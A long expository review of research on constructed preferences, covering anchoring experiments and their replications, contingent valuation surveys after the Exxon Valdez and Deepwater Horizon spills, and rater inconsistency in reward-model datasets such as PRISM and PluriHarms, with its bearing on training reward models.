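Suppose an engineer fits a reward model to the 50-cent group's answers and tests it in the usual way, on answers held back from the same group. The model will predict them well, having learned that longer sounds are worse and by what proportion. But the engineer can't learn from this test that a different opening question would have made the prices a third lower, because everyone in the group was asked the same one.

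The error can grow outside the range of the data. In another version of the experiment, small groups of students bid against each other for the chance to earn money by listening to noise, after being given an anchor price of 10 cents or $1. For ten seconds of noise, the average bids were 24 and 47 cents, a gap of 23 cents. For sixty seconds, they were 67 cents and $2.11, a gap of $1.44. If the engineer drew a straight line through the two averages for each anchor, both lines would slope the right way. Extended to an hour of noise, which no participant had made a choice about, they would predict prices of about $31 and $118.

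Sometimes the starting point even determines whether people see an experience as good or bad. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) asked half of a class whether they would pay $2 to hear their professor read poetry, and the other half whether they would come if he paid them $2. After learning that the reading would be free, 35% of those who had considered paying wanted to attend, against 8% of those who had considered being paid. The result was similar (49% against 9%) in a later experiment with 81 students, who all heard a minute of the poetry first and could see that the last digit of their social security number determined which question they answered. Depending on which group it was fitted to, a reward model would treat the reading as something about half the students want or as something they should be spared.

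### How well the results have held up

*One Swallow Doesn’t Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated the main noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The 10-cent group asked for 19.60 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 25.20. This 29% difference could easily have arisen by chance, and it was smaller than the 50% difference in the original. The effect was 0.26 standard deviations, down from about 0.94. Both teams had capped answers above a dollar, and without the cap the difference in Bologna disappeared.

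Maniadis and colleagues also explain why a first, surprising result deserves caution even when the researchers have done nothing wrong. Suppose that 10 in every 100 surprising hypotheses are true, and that researchers detect 80% of true effects and mistakenly report an effect for 5% of false hypotheses. For every 100 hypotheses tested, they will announce 8 true effects and 4.5 false ones, so an announced effect has a 64% chance of being real. If ten teams independently test each hypothesis and the first success gets published, the chance drops to 22%. Two successful replications raise it to 91%.

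*Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2013), a post on the research blog Data Colada, argues that this replication proved little. Its results were compatible with no effect and also with a sizeable one of 0.64 standard deviations. Nearly half of the Bologna prices were 10 cents or less, so an anchor had little room to lower them. The length of the sound also had a weaker effect in Bologna than at MIT. In both places, the anchor's percentage effect was a little over a third of the effect of lengthening the sound from 10 to 60 seconds. Maniadis and colleagues had themselves warned against drawing conclusions from one small experiment.

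A larger experiment, in Amsterdam, found no effect. Each of its 316 participants rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price of up to €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that amount, and then named their lowest selling price. People with the highest rolls asked for only 4% to 7% more than people with the lowest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experimenters then combined the results of 19 studies in which participants' answers had real consequences. In the few studies where participants could plainly see that the anchor was random, it made no difference. In the others it had a sizeable effect, which was larger for unfamiliar things, such as nasty drinks and noises, than for familiar ones like wine and chocolate.

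Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies, many of which involved no real payments. The correlation between the anchor and the price people gave was about 0.27 or 0.29, depending on the method, which is a moderate effect and smaller than early studies reported. The correlation was about 0.2 for random anchors and about 0.4 for anchors with some connection to the good. Whether participants had money at stake made no clear difference.

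The two reviews disagree about random anchors partly because they classify them differently. Li and colleagues count a social security number as random. The Amsterdam team doubted that participants always see it that way, because about a third of participants in one earlier study thought the number was informative.

If people move towards an anchor because they take it as a hint, anchoring looks more like a reasonable response to uncertainty than a mental glitch. Even so, a person with a firm price for the noise wouldn't need a hint. People who rate outcomes for a reward model see many possible hints, such as a slider's starting position or an example answer, and hardly any of them are visibly random. The effect on their answers is probably smaller than the experiments of 2003 suggested, and it is likely to be greatest for unfamiliar outcomes, where a reward model has the least other data.

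Independent replications have become more important since some of Ariely's other work came into question. In August, Uri, Joe and Leif (2026) presented evidence in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* that someone had tampered with or fabricated data behind a 2002 paper on deadlines by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. The journal retracted the paper in September, Ariely's second retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*. Ariely said that the data could not be trusted and that he was not sure how this had happened. None of this concerns *Coherent Arbitrariness* directly. The same bloggers examined that paper's statistics in 2013 and judged selective reporting an unlikely explanation for its results, but their check was not designed to detect altered data. Maniadis and colleagues report that the data from the main noise experiment are lost, so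 nobody can check them for tampering.

### Imagining a new taste

People don't value new things at random, even if the prices they put on them are easy to influence. For familiar actions, the brain can keep something like a running average of the rewards that followed. This works for the usual sandwich but not for a dish nobody has made before. *Cortical and Hippocampal Correlates of Deliberation during Model-Based Decisions for Rewards* (Bornstein and Daw, 2013) describes another method, which draws on associations people learned for other reasons. A chess player uses it to predict an opponent's reply, and it is especially important when all the options are new.

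Barron, Dolan and Behrens (2013), in *Online evaluation of novel choices by simultaneous representation of multiple memories*, studied how people value foods they have never tasted but whose ingredients they know. Someone who has had tea and jelly, for example, can imagine a jelly made from tea. The researchers used brain scans to measure repetition suppression, in which brain cells respond less strongly to something they have just responded to. This can show whether two thoughts involve the same cells.

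When people imagined a new food, they briefly called up several memories at once in the hippocampus, a region central to memory, and in the medial prefrontal cortex, which is involved in judging value. Barron and colleagues suggest that this joint activity trains the brain's valuation system, so that people can act on an experience they have only imagined. After the scan, an auction measured how much participants valued each food, using the same kind of random-price rule as the noise experiments.

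People therefore seem to construct the value of a new food when they need it. A reward model does something similar when it combines features it has learned separately, and McFadden's forecast for the new railway shows that this can work well. Both methods depend on the parts behaving the same way together as they do separately, and on having the right parts. Someone who knows tea and jelly knows a good deal about tea jelly, but the residents of an island town may have few memories that would help them imagine years without their bridge. The memories that come to mind may also depend on how someone asks the question. That would fit the results on anchors, although Barron and colleagues did not test it.

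### Are preferences made or discovered?

Although Plott had failed to get rid of preference reversals, he did not adopt Slovic's view. In 1996 he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and something at stake to find out what they are. Their early answers may be impulsive or confused, but later ones get closer to those preferences. If the hypothesis is right, many laboratory experiments measure people's choices before they have learned what they prefer.

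Slovic reports that two teams, Chu and Chu in 1990 and Cox and Grether in 1994, eliminated reversals in markets that used repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Trading alone was not enough, since an earlier team had let people trade bets in an experimental market and still observed reversals.

Experience can also make people's choices more stable outside a market. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) introduced 84 students to unpleasant sounds that varied in loudness, length and pay. One group only read descriptions of the sounds, a second heard them, a third made easy choices in which one sound was clearly the better deal, and a fourth made hard choices that involved trade-offs. Preferences stabilised fastest among the students who had made the hard choices.

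These results fit either theory, because people whose answers settle down may have found a preference or may have made one and stuck to it. Penalties don't distinguish the two. A gambler can stop losing chips to the experimenter either by lowering the price they put on the long shot or by starting to choose it, and the penalty doesn't show which change reflects what the gambler wanted.

A more telling test is to start similar groups from different points. If their members have the same kind of underlying preferences, experience should bring the groups together. In the noise auction, bids within each group moved closer together over nine rounds, but the groups that started with 10 cents stayed well below those that started with $1. The average payment for a sound was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the $1 groups. With only 53 bidders and nine rounds, this is limited evidence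 against Plott, but it does show that agreement within a market doesn't necessarily mean people have discovered their underlying preferences. Trading also pulled people's prices towards their own group's average in the Amsterdam wine experiment, but that may simply be because other traders' bids are some evidence of what the wine costs in a shop.

For an outcome that happens only once, the argument is harder to settle, because repetition and feedback are unavailable. Residents can't practise losing their only bridge, and they find out what the loss is like only after they have decided. Experience with other decisions might help them, but years of paying to avoid various discomforts had not given the MIT students a stable price for an unpleasant noise.

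The residents already have a preference about the bridge but have had no chance to discover it if Plott is right, and they will have none until they form one if Slovic is right. Either way, their first answers would be poor training data. On Plott's view, a better procedure would aim to find the answer that practice would have revealed. Slovic favours a careful and open process for building an answer, and quotes an earlier article he wrote with Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein, which says that the people who run such a process should work as architects, not as archaeologists.

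Medicine already involves decisions of this kind, since most patients face a given operation only once. Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that if patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to create those preferences. MacLean thought doctors should do this knowingly and without dominating the patient, which takes much more conversation than the usual request for consent. A developer who writes the questions for a reward model has similar influence over the answers, but usually has no conversation with the people answering.

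### From small stakes to large ones

Most of these experiments involved a few dollars at most. That is enough to refute the claim that orderly choices always come from preferences people already had, since an irrelevant question about 10 or 50 cents should not affect choices made that way. But raising the stakes tenfold from a few cents doesn't show how strongly an anchor would influence a decision about emigrating.

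In the Tom Sawyer paper, Ariely and colleagues suggest that major decisions may be even more arbitrary than small ones, because a marriage or a move abroad brings a long mixture of good and bad experiences that is harder to sum up than fifteen minutes of poetry. This is an argument, not an experimental result. However, people often think about such decisions for months and ask others for advice, whereas the students in the laboratory had a few minutes and little reason to care.

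There is some evidence about more serious subjects, though only from hypothetical questions. Slovic describes a study in which people chose between two road safety programmes, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other participants saw the same programmes with one figure missing, such as the cost, and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. The form of the question therefore affected people's answers even on an important subject. The study doesn't show whether it would also affect people with real responsibility for the roads.

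The idea of a range of acceptable prices suggests where large decisions may be safer. Someone who would pay between $5 and $30 for a bottle of wine will turn it down at $60, whatever their social security number. For a disaster, the range may be very wide but lie entirely on the bad side. The islanders may be certain that they don't want to lose their bridge but have no idea how much extra tax they would pay to reduce the chance of losing it from 2% to 1%. A reward model could then learn from their answers that the loss would be bad, but the answers would be a poor guide to how bad, because anchors moved answers about amounts most easily.

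## Surveys that put a price on unprecedented losses

An interviewer could ask the islanders how much extra tax they would pay to protect their bridge. Economists have been asking the public questions of this kind since 1963. In a contingent valuation survey, an interviewer describes a loss that has no market price and asks people what they would pay to prevent it. A person's willingness to pay is the most they would pay to prevent the loss, and their willingness to accept is the least they would take to put up with it.

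Contingent valuation surveys exist because some losses don't show up in what people buy or do. Anglers who drive two hours to a bay show that it is worth at least the drive. People who will never visit the bay may also mind if oil covers it, but their spending and travel don't show this. Economists call what the bay is worth to these people its passive use value. In 1989 a US federal court ruled that governments could claim damages for lost passive use under two pollution laws. The regulations under one of them, Superfund, explicitly recognise contingent valuation as a way to estimate such losses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources*.

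### The Exxon Valdez survey

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. One estimate of the loss to people who would have used the Sound for recreation was about $4 million. The State of Alaska, which was preparing to sue, wanted to know what the spill had cost everybody else. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe their attempt to estimate that cost in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*.

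They spent 18 months developing the questionnaire, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then visited a random sample of American homes and questioned 1,043 people, a response rate of 75%. They spent almost half of each 40-minute interview explaining the spill, a programme to prevent another one and how households would pay for it, using maps and photographs. They told respondents that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, but that no species faced extinction and bird numbers should recover within five years. Under the programme, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound and prevent a second such spill. Interviewers asked each respondent whether they would vote for the programme if it cost their household a single tax payment, which was set at $10, $30, $60 or $120 for different respondents. The share in favour was 67% at $10, 52%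 at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120.

In principle, the team should have asked how much compensation people would accept, since the damage had already happened. But people tend to find that question implausible because they don't think of a public bay as theirs to sell, so the team asked how much they would pay instead. Asking about willingness to pay also gives lower figures, and the team wanted an estimate that Exxon could not call inflated. For the same reason, they showed no pictures of oiled birds and counted "not sure" as a vote against.

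After asking a follow-up question about a higher or lower amount, the team estimated that the median household would pay $30. Multiplying this by the number of English-speaking households gave $2.8 billion, which the team presented as a lower bound. Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion, on top of more than $2 billion it spent on response and restoration. The Coast Guard later introduced a very similar escort programme, and one of its ships pushed a tanker with faulty steering clear of rocks about 100 feet away.

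The same votes also support much larger totals. Counting each person at the lowest amount consistent with their answers gives an average of $53.60 and a total of $4.87 billion. A smooth curve fitted to the votes gives an average of $79.20 and a total of $7.19 billion. Much of the difference depends on the 9% or so of people who would have paid more than $250, the highest amount in the questionnaire. The first calculation counts each of them at $250, and they account for $22 of the $53.60. If they would really have paid $500 each, the average would be about $76. The survey didn't ask them about amounts above $250, so the curve extrapolates there, as the two festival functions did beyond ten festivals.

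Respondents appear to have taken the questions seriously. Only 17 agreed to pay more than 1% of their income, and people who expected a second spill to be worse than the first were willing to pay more. When another organisation repeated the survey two years later, the results were almost identical. This is good evidence that the questionnaire produces stable answers, but weaker evidence that people had those preferences beforehand, since the second group heard the same explanation and the same four amounts.

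Respondents also based their answers on the outcome they expected, which was not always the one the interviewer described. About a third doubted that the escort ships would prevent most of the damage. Carson and colleagues estimate that median willingness to pay would have been $42 if everyone had believed the ships would do so. A reward model fitted to these votes would link people's answers to an outcome that many of them did not expect.

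### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Exxon paid for its own research. In one experiment, reported in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked visitors to two shopping malls the most they would pay to cover open ponds of waste oil, which would save the migratory waterfowl dying in them. One group read that 2,000 birds were dying each year, another read 20,000 and a third read 200,000.

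The averages were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. Desvousges recalled in 2010 that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers discarded about 29% of the answers, including refusals to name a number and implausibly large sums. Another is that the remaining answers varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real difference of $20 or $30 between the smallest and largest programmes. But it could hardly have missed payments that grew anywhere near as fast as the number of birds.

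The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) appointed a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to judge whether contingent valuation was reliable enough to use. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) noted that the questionnaires had described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", so some respondents may have treated both as a tiny fraction. The panel still found it hard to see the answers as a consistent set of choices.

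Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that such answers express attitudes, not prices. In their account, the question brings to mind a typical case, perhaps one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil. People's offers depend on how bad they feel about that bird, so the number of birds hardly matters. In an earlier study, 1,441 museum visitors judged 37 public issues, such as a threat to peregrine falcons. Some said how much they would pay, while others rated importance, political support or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The answers to all four questions ranked the issues in much the same order, as one would expect if people were expressing one feeling on four scales.

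If this account is right, a dollar figure is useful for judging which problem upsets people more, but not very useful for judging what they would give up to solve it. Kahneman and colleagues also describe a study in which people would pay $85 to protect Alaska's coast from oil spills when they considered it alone. Other respondents first said what they would pay for environmental protection in general and then divided up that sum, and they gave Alaska's coast 29 cents.

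The ranking of problems can also change when people consider one after another. In one small study, people who had considered only one problem rated damage to coral reefs as more important than a rise in a type of cancer among the elderly (3.78 against 3.24). People who had just considered the other problem rated the cancer as more important (4.26 against 3.62). Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people judge a reef against other environmental problems, and only remember that they care more about human health when they compare the two.

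Side-by-side comparisons, the usual data for reward models, would make the number of birds hard to ignore. Almost everyone would surely rather save 200,000 than 2,000. But the panel did not let surveys demonstrate sensitivity to size by asking each person about several sizes of disaster, because people would then give larger answers for larger disasters merely to look consistent. An engineer who collects only side-by-side comparisons would therefore conclude that people care about numbers, even though separate ratings alone might suggest that they don't.

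### Rules for a reliable answer

The panel asked whether a survey could be good enough to inform a court, and set rules for one. It did not require proof that people had a price in mind before the interview. Under the rules, researchers should interview a random sample, preferably face to face, and check that people understand and believe what they are told. They should remind people, just before the main question, of similar places that the accident left unharmed, and make clear that money spent on this programme can't be spent on anything else.

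The main question should be a referendum with a stated cost. People seldom have to name a price for a public good, but they do vote on taxes, and someone who expects the result to count has no reason to vote against their own view. Where two designs are equally defensible, researchers should choose the one that gives the lower figure. This partly offsets people's tendency to promise more than they pay. In a foreword to the 2010 edition of Desvousges and colleagues' report, Kevin Boyle cites a review of 28 studies comparing hypothetical payments with real ones, which found a median overestimate of 35%.

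A weakness of the referendum format is that the stated cost can act as an anchor, like the 10 or 50 cents in the noise experiments. Kahneman and colleagues think this explains why yes-or-no questions yield higher estimates than open-ended ones.

The panel also wanted people to be able to decline to answer. It noted that nearly a quarter of respondents in national surveys choose "don't know" on most questions about attitudes if the interviewer offers it, but that the same people pick a side if the interviewer doesn't. Someone who asks people to choose between A and B without a third option will unknowingly collect answers from people who have no opinion.

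Finally, the panel put the burden of proof on the researchers. It would judge a survey unreliable if, among other faults, people's answers did not respond adequately to the scale of the damage. This became known as the scope test. Arrow and colleagues concluded that a survey that followed the rules could be the "starting point" for a court's assessment of damages, just as companies rely on market research for products that don't exist yet. Because such market research predicts relative demand better than absolute demand, they suggested valuing a few standard oil spills once, perhaps with a jury of experts, and then asking the public only how each new spill compares with those. Kahneman and colleagues, who thought the theory behind contingent valuation was wrong, made much the same proposal.

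### Deepwater Horizon and the scope test

Practitioners concede that some surveys fail the scope test but say that careful design can usually prevent this. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a defence of the method, cites more than 30 tests with independent samples in answer to the charge that hardly anyone except the method's critics had run proper tests. Kahneman and colleagues accept that people sometimes respond to scale but think they respond far too little. They cite a survey about chlorinated drinking water in which the risk was 600 times larger for one group than for another, but willingness to pay was only about four times higher ($15.23 compared with $3.78).

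The best-funded test came after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, which released about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. A team working for the federal government spent more than three years developing a survey, and interviewers questioned 3,656 people in their homes. The response rate was 48%, well below the Alaska survey's. Each respondent voted on whether to pay a tax, set at one of five amounts, for a programme to prevent the damage from another such spill. Some heard only about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips, while others also heard about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

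| One-off tax | For, smaller set of injuries | For, larger set of injuries |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

Support fell as the tax rose, and at every tax it was higher for the larger set. The team's lower bound for average willingness to pay was $136 for the smaller set and $153 for the larger. The larger figure comes to $17.2 billion across all the households the sample represented. BP's 2016 settlement included $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources. The negotiations are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the survey affected the sum.

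This is evidence against the claim that people never respond to scope, but it is less clear how much it shows about prices. Five further kinds of wildlife raised the average by an eighth, and we have no theory for judging whether that is too little. In an earlier survey, people would pay more to save two fish species and two bird species than to save the fish alone. Kahneman and colleagues objected that people might just care more about bald eagles than about white croakers. The same could be true here of dolphins and snails.

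The economist Peter Diamond proposed a harder test. Apart from small income effects, what people would pay for both sets of protection should equal what they would pay for the first, plus what they would pay for the second once they had the first. To run this test in the Gulf, the team would have needed a third group of respondents, who assumed the first set was already in place and voted only on the second, which included dolphins and turtles.

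The average also depends heavily on the highest tax in the questionnaire. A simple lower-bound calculation from the votes in the table gives about $152 for the larger set, and about $122 of that comes from the 28% who accepted $435. If the survey had stopped at $265, the same calculation would have given about $105. *Fat tails and truncated bids in contingent valuation* (Parsons and Myers, 2016) shows that this problem, in which many people accept even very high amounts, affects even the cautious methods that economists adopted partly to avoid it.

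### Hopeless, or merely difficult?

The economist Jerry Hausman had worked on the subject since the Exxon Valdez case. In *Contingent Valuation*, published before the Gulf results appeared, Hausman (2012) called the method "hopeless" after two decades of research. He thought scope was probably its most intractable problem, because respondents often have no stable preferences and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". He argued that the surveys should have zero weight in public decisions until researchers solve such problems. Congress could decide without them, or experts could estimate the cost of restoring the damaged habitat.

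Carson and colleagues had already answered the last suggestion. Dead animals can't be restored, so somebody has to decide how much new habitat would make up for them, and that depends on how much the public valued what it lost. Leaving passive-use value out of the calculation in effect sets it at zero. This is a strong reason to estimate that value, but it doesn't show that any particular estimate is correct.

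Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious?*, replied to Hausman's criticisms but did not claim to settle the debate in the method's favour, and it remains unsettled. The Gulf survey showed that a very expensive questionnaire can get people to offer more money to prevent greater damage, which is less than Diamond's test requires.

Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, agree with Hausman that people often construct their answers when asked, but draw a different conclusion. They call for a "building code", a set of guidelines for avoiding known faults in how people construct preferences. On this view, an answer formed during an interview may be good enough to use if the person understood the outcome, considered what they would give up and was not led by the wording.

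Payne and colleagues add that the code must depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. Someone designing a policy has reason to want the view people would reach with good information and time to think. Someone predicting a referendum needs the view people will hold on voting day, after seeing any misleading advertisements. One questionnaire may not serve both purposes. Kahneman and colleagues, citing this paper, say that a survey can predict a referendum only if the two have the same context and framing.

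### Predicting the answer without asking

A developer could train a model on past questionnaires and votes, then use it to predict how the public would vote on preventing a new disaster. A survey can partly test these predictions. If the model predicts that 38% of respondents would accept a $135 tax and 55% do, it is wrong. Researchers can also change the number of birds in the description and check whether the model's predictions change as people's answers do.

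But a model could pass these tests by reproducing the faults of the surveys. One that predicted the waterfowl answers perfectly would value saving another 198,000 birds at $8 per household. If saving them cost $10 per household, a system maximising the model's score would let them die. Those who think people have a price for birds would blame the survey for measuring it badly. On Kahneman and colleagues' view, people have no underlying price for the model to get wrong. More surveys of the same kind could not settle the disagreement, because both views predict the same answers.

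The developer would also have to choose which questionnaire the model should simulate answers to. Answers to one questionnaire valued the Alaskan coast at $85, while answers to another valued it at 29 cents. The Exxon Valdez interviewers could tell people what oil had done to the Sound because the spill had already happened. For a disaster without precedent, somebody would have to make up that part of the interview, and the predicted vote would depend on what they wrote. Whether such a prediction could have any of the authority of a real vote is a separate question.

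Past surveys also provide little basis for extrapolation. Deepwater Horizon released about twelve times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez. A model trained only on the Alaskan votes might have multiplied the $53.60 by twelve and predicted about $650 per household, or it might have ignored the spill's size and predicted $53.60 again. The Gulf survey's lower bound was $153, and some of that increase reflects two decades of inflation and a higher top tax. The Alaskan votes could not have shown which rule to use, because every respondent had voted on a spill of the same size.

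## Repeated ratings: how much preference the training data contain

Developers who collect ratings of language models' replies rarely ask anyone the same question twice, so they can't tell a settled view from one made up on the spot. Survey researchers have long known that they can check by asking again. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their own answers at another time. Many of them seemed to have no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues apply the same check to the kind of ratings used to train reward models.

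The researchers sort ratings by how much they reveal about what the rater wants. Non-attitudes reveal nothing, constructed preferences reveal a little, and genuine preferences reveal the most. Genuine preferences last, stay the same when the question is reworded, and predict what the person does, although some are firmer than others. A fourth category, measurement artefacts, covers ratings spoiled by the procedure, as when someone misreads the scale. The researchers would discard non-attitudes, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, fix the procedure where it produces artefacts, and train on the genuine preferences.

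One of their tests is to show a rater the same item again, where a large change in the score suggests a non-attitude. Another is to reword an item without changing its meaning, where a large change suggests a constructed preference. Neither test can detect a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean something the developer didn't intend.

### PRISM and PluriHarms

The ratings come from two public datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire et al., 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included many borderline requests.

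Ghafouri and colleagues found near-repeats using an embedding, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if one person's scores for two similar prompts were at least 15 points apart. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

These figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves. PRISM raters begin each conversation by scoring up to four models' replies to one prompt, and different replies may deserve different scores. Of 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs that the researchers examined further, only 65 involved the same reply. Those 136 were 19.9% of one pool of similar pairs, but in a much larger pool with the same similarity cut-off, 54.9% were inconsistent, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are included. In PluriHarms, all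 the similar ratings come from seven pairs of requests, and the researchers judged one request to be more harmful than the other in four of these. By their breakdown, in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs, the rater correctly scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher.

Exact repeats are better evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. The average gap was 35 points.

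| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 |

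The researchers assigned the categories partly by subject. They could think of no reason to care about a greeting, so they classed large swings in scores for greetings as non-attitudes. That largely explains why all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like fell into that category. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of those was classed as a non-attitude. The raters also scored replies alongside others, so a plain greeting may have looked worse next to a better one. And since the researchers classified only cases in which the scores differed, the table can't show how often people give the same score again.

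The rewording test used three pairs of PluriHarms requests that a single researcher had judged equivalent. One pair asked how to push a nuclear reactor to dangerous power by manipulating its boron levels and defeating its safety systems. One rater gave 100 to the first version and 0 to the second, and 24% of all raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart. The figure was 22% for a pair about finding weaknesses in software and 5% for a pair about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs. The Goldman Sachs questions are equivalent only in being harmless.

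In the reactor result, the average score was 79.6 for one wording and 64.7 for the other, so the wording seems to have shifted the whole group's scores. Hiring more raters would not remove a difference like that.

### Would dropping inconsistent raters help?

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters affect the verdicts a developer would train on. No one rated a PluriHarms request twice, so they measured inconsistency indirectly. They divided the spread of each person's scores on one theme, such as privacy, by the spread of an equally large random sample of that person's scores. A ratio near 1 means the scores on a theme are as scattered as scores picked at random. The half of raters with the lower ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half.

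This ratio can make careful raters look inconsistent. Suppose five requests about privacy range from how to lock a phone to how to track a former partner. A rater who scores all five at 90 gets a ratio of zero, while one who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 gets a much higher ratio without contradicting themselves. A rater who condemns everything on a sensitive theme will therefore look both consistent and strict, which may explain part of the 13-point difference.

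The paper's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters, as a developer on a budget might, and compared their majority verdicts with those from the full pool. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published figure probably comes from adding these together, which gives 28 requests, or 18.7%.

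Eleven per cent is still a lot of safety verdicts to depend on who is in the pool. But Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether filtering would produce a better reward model. Developers also couldn't easily screen people in advance, because age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

### Carelessness and noise

Inattention is a simpler explanation for the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies vary with wording and subject and persist among raters who pass attention checks, though they admit that they can't observe what raters were thinking. The cause hardly matters for the greetings, because a bored rater's score is as useless as a non-attitude. It matters more for the reactor requests, because a bored rater may have a firm view about sabotage that a more careful session would bring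 out.

Another objection is that a better statistical model could account for unreliable answers, for example by adding a reliability parameter for each rater and a difficulty parameter for each item to the Bradley–Terry formula. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that such a model would treat unreliable answers as differing only in how noisy they are. It wouldn't distinguish an answer that contains no information from one that is informative only for a particular wording. They add that the errors lean towards leniency, while noise models usually assume that errors cancel out. Their first argument is stronger, because the second relies on the ratio that penalises careful raters.

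Even errors that do cancel out distort the fitted rewards. Suppose 90 people in 100 prefer A to B, but each answer has a 14% chance of being reversed. Then 79% of the answers will favour A, and A's fitted reward will exceed B's by 1.3 when it should exceed it by 2.2. A will still be ahead, but collecting more answers will not correct the size of its lead.

There is good evidence that the order survives. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants about two years later to compare four models. After each set of conversations, people scored and ranked the models. A person's top-scoring model was also their top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Across the whole group, however, first choices, scores and hypothetical payments all put the four models in the same order. The participants also reread what they had written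 in 2023 about how AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. It is easy to agree with one's own old statement, but people with no views at all might have agreed less often.

Individuals' preferences are harder to estimate than those of groups. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analyses the original PRISM ratings and finds that people differ in stable ways in how they weigh the features of a reply. But estimates of each person's weights from short rating histories were poorly reproducible.

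### Who should get the kidney?

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in up to five ways, including how long they had waited and how many years of life they would gain. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

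People made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on three pairs with an obvious answer, and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs. Boerstler and colleagues report that people changed their answers to controversial cases around 10% to 18% of the time across the two studies. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study never changed an answer to any of the six pairs.

These people were not answering at random. Someone who tossed a coin twenty times would get the more common result on about 59% of the tosses on average, well below 86%. They were not rushing either. In one controversial case, they spent an average of 14 seconds on answers that went against their usual choice and 9 seconds on the others. They were least stable when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

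That pattern is compatible with a settled preference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person who always scores one patient 1.8 higher than another will still choose the lower-scored patient 14% of the time. Changed answers count under the formula as evidence that the choice was close, and in many cases that may be right. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients still care which of them is chosen, even though the doctor may be indifferent.

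People also appear to have changed how they decided. The researchers fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. For a fixed rule applied without error, agreement was 89%, so the small amount of data per session explains only part of the disagreement. Models of two different people agreed on 73%. Those models were less noisy because they used all of each person's sessions, so the gap between 73% and 80% probably understates somewhat how much more people resemble themselves than each other.

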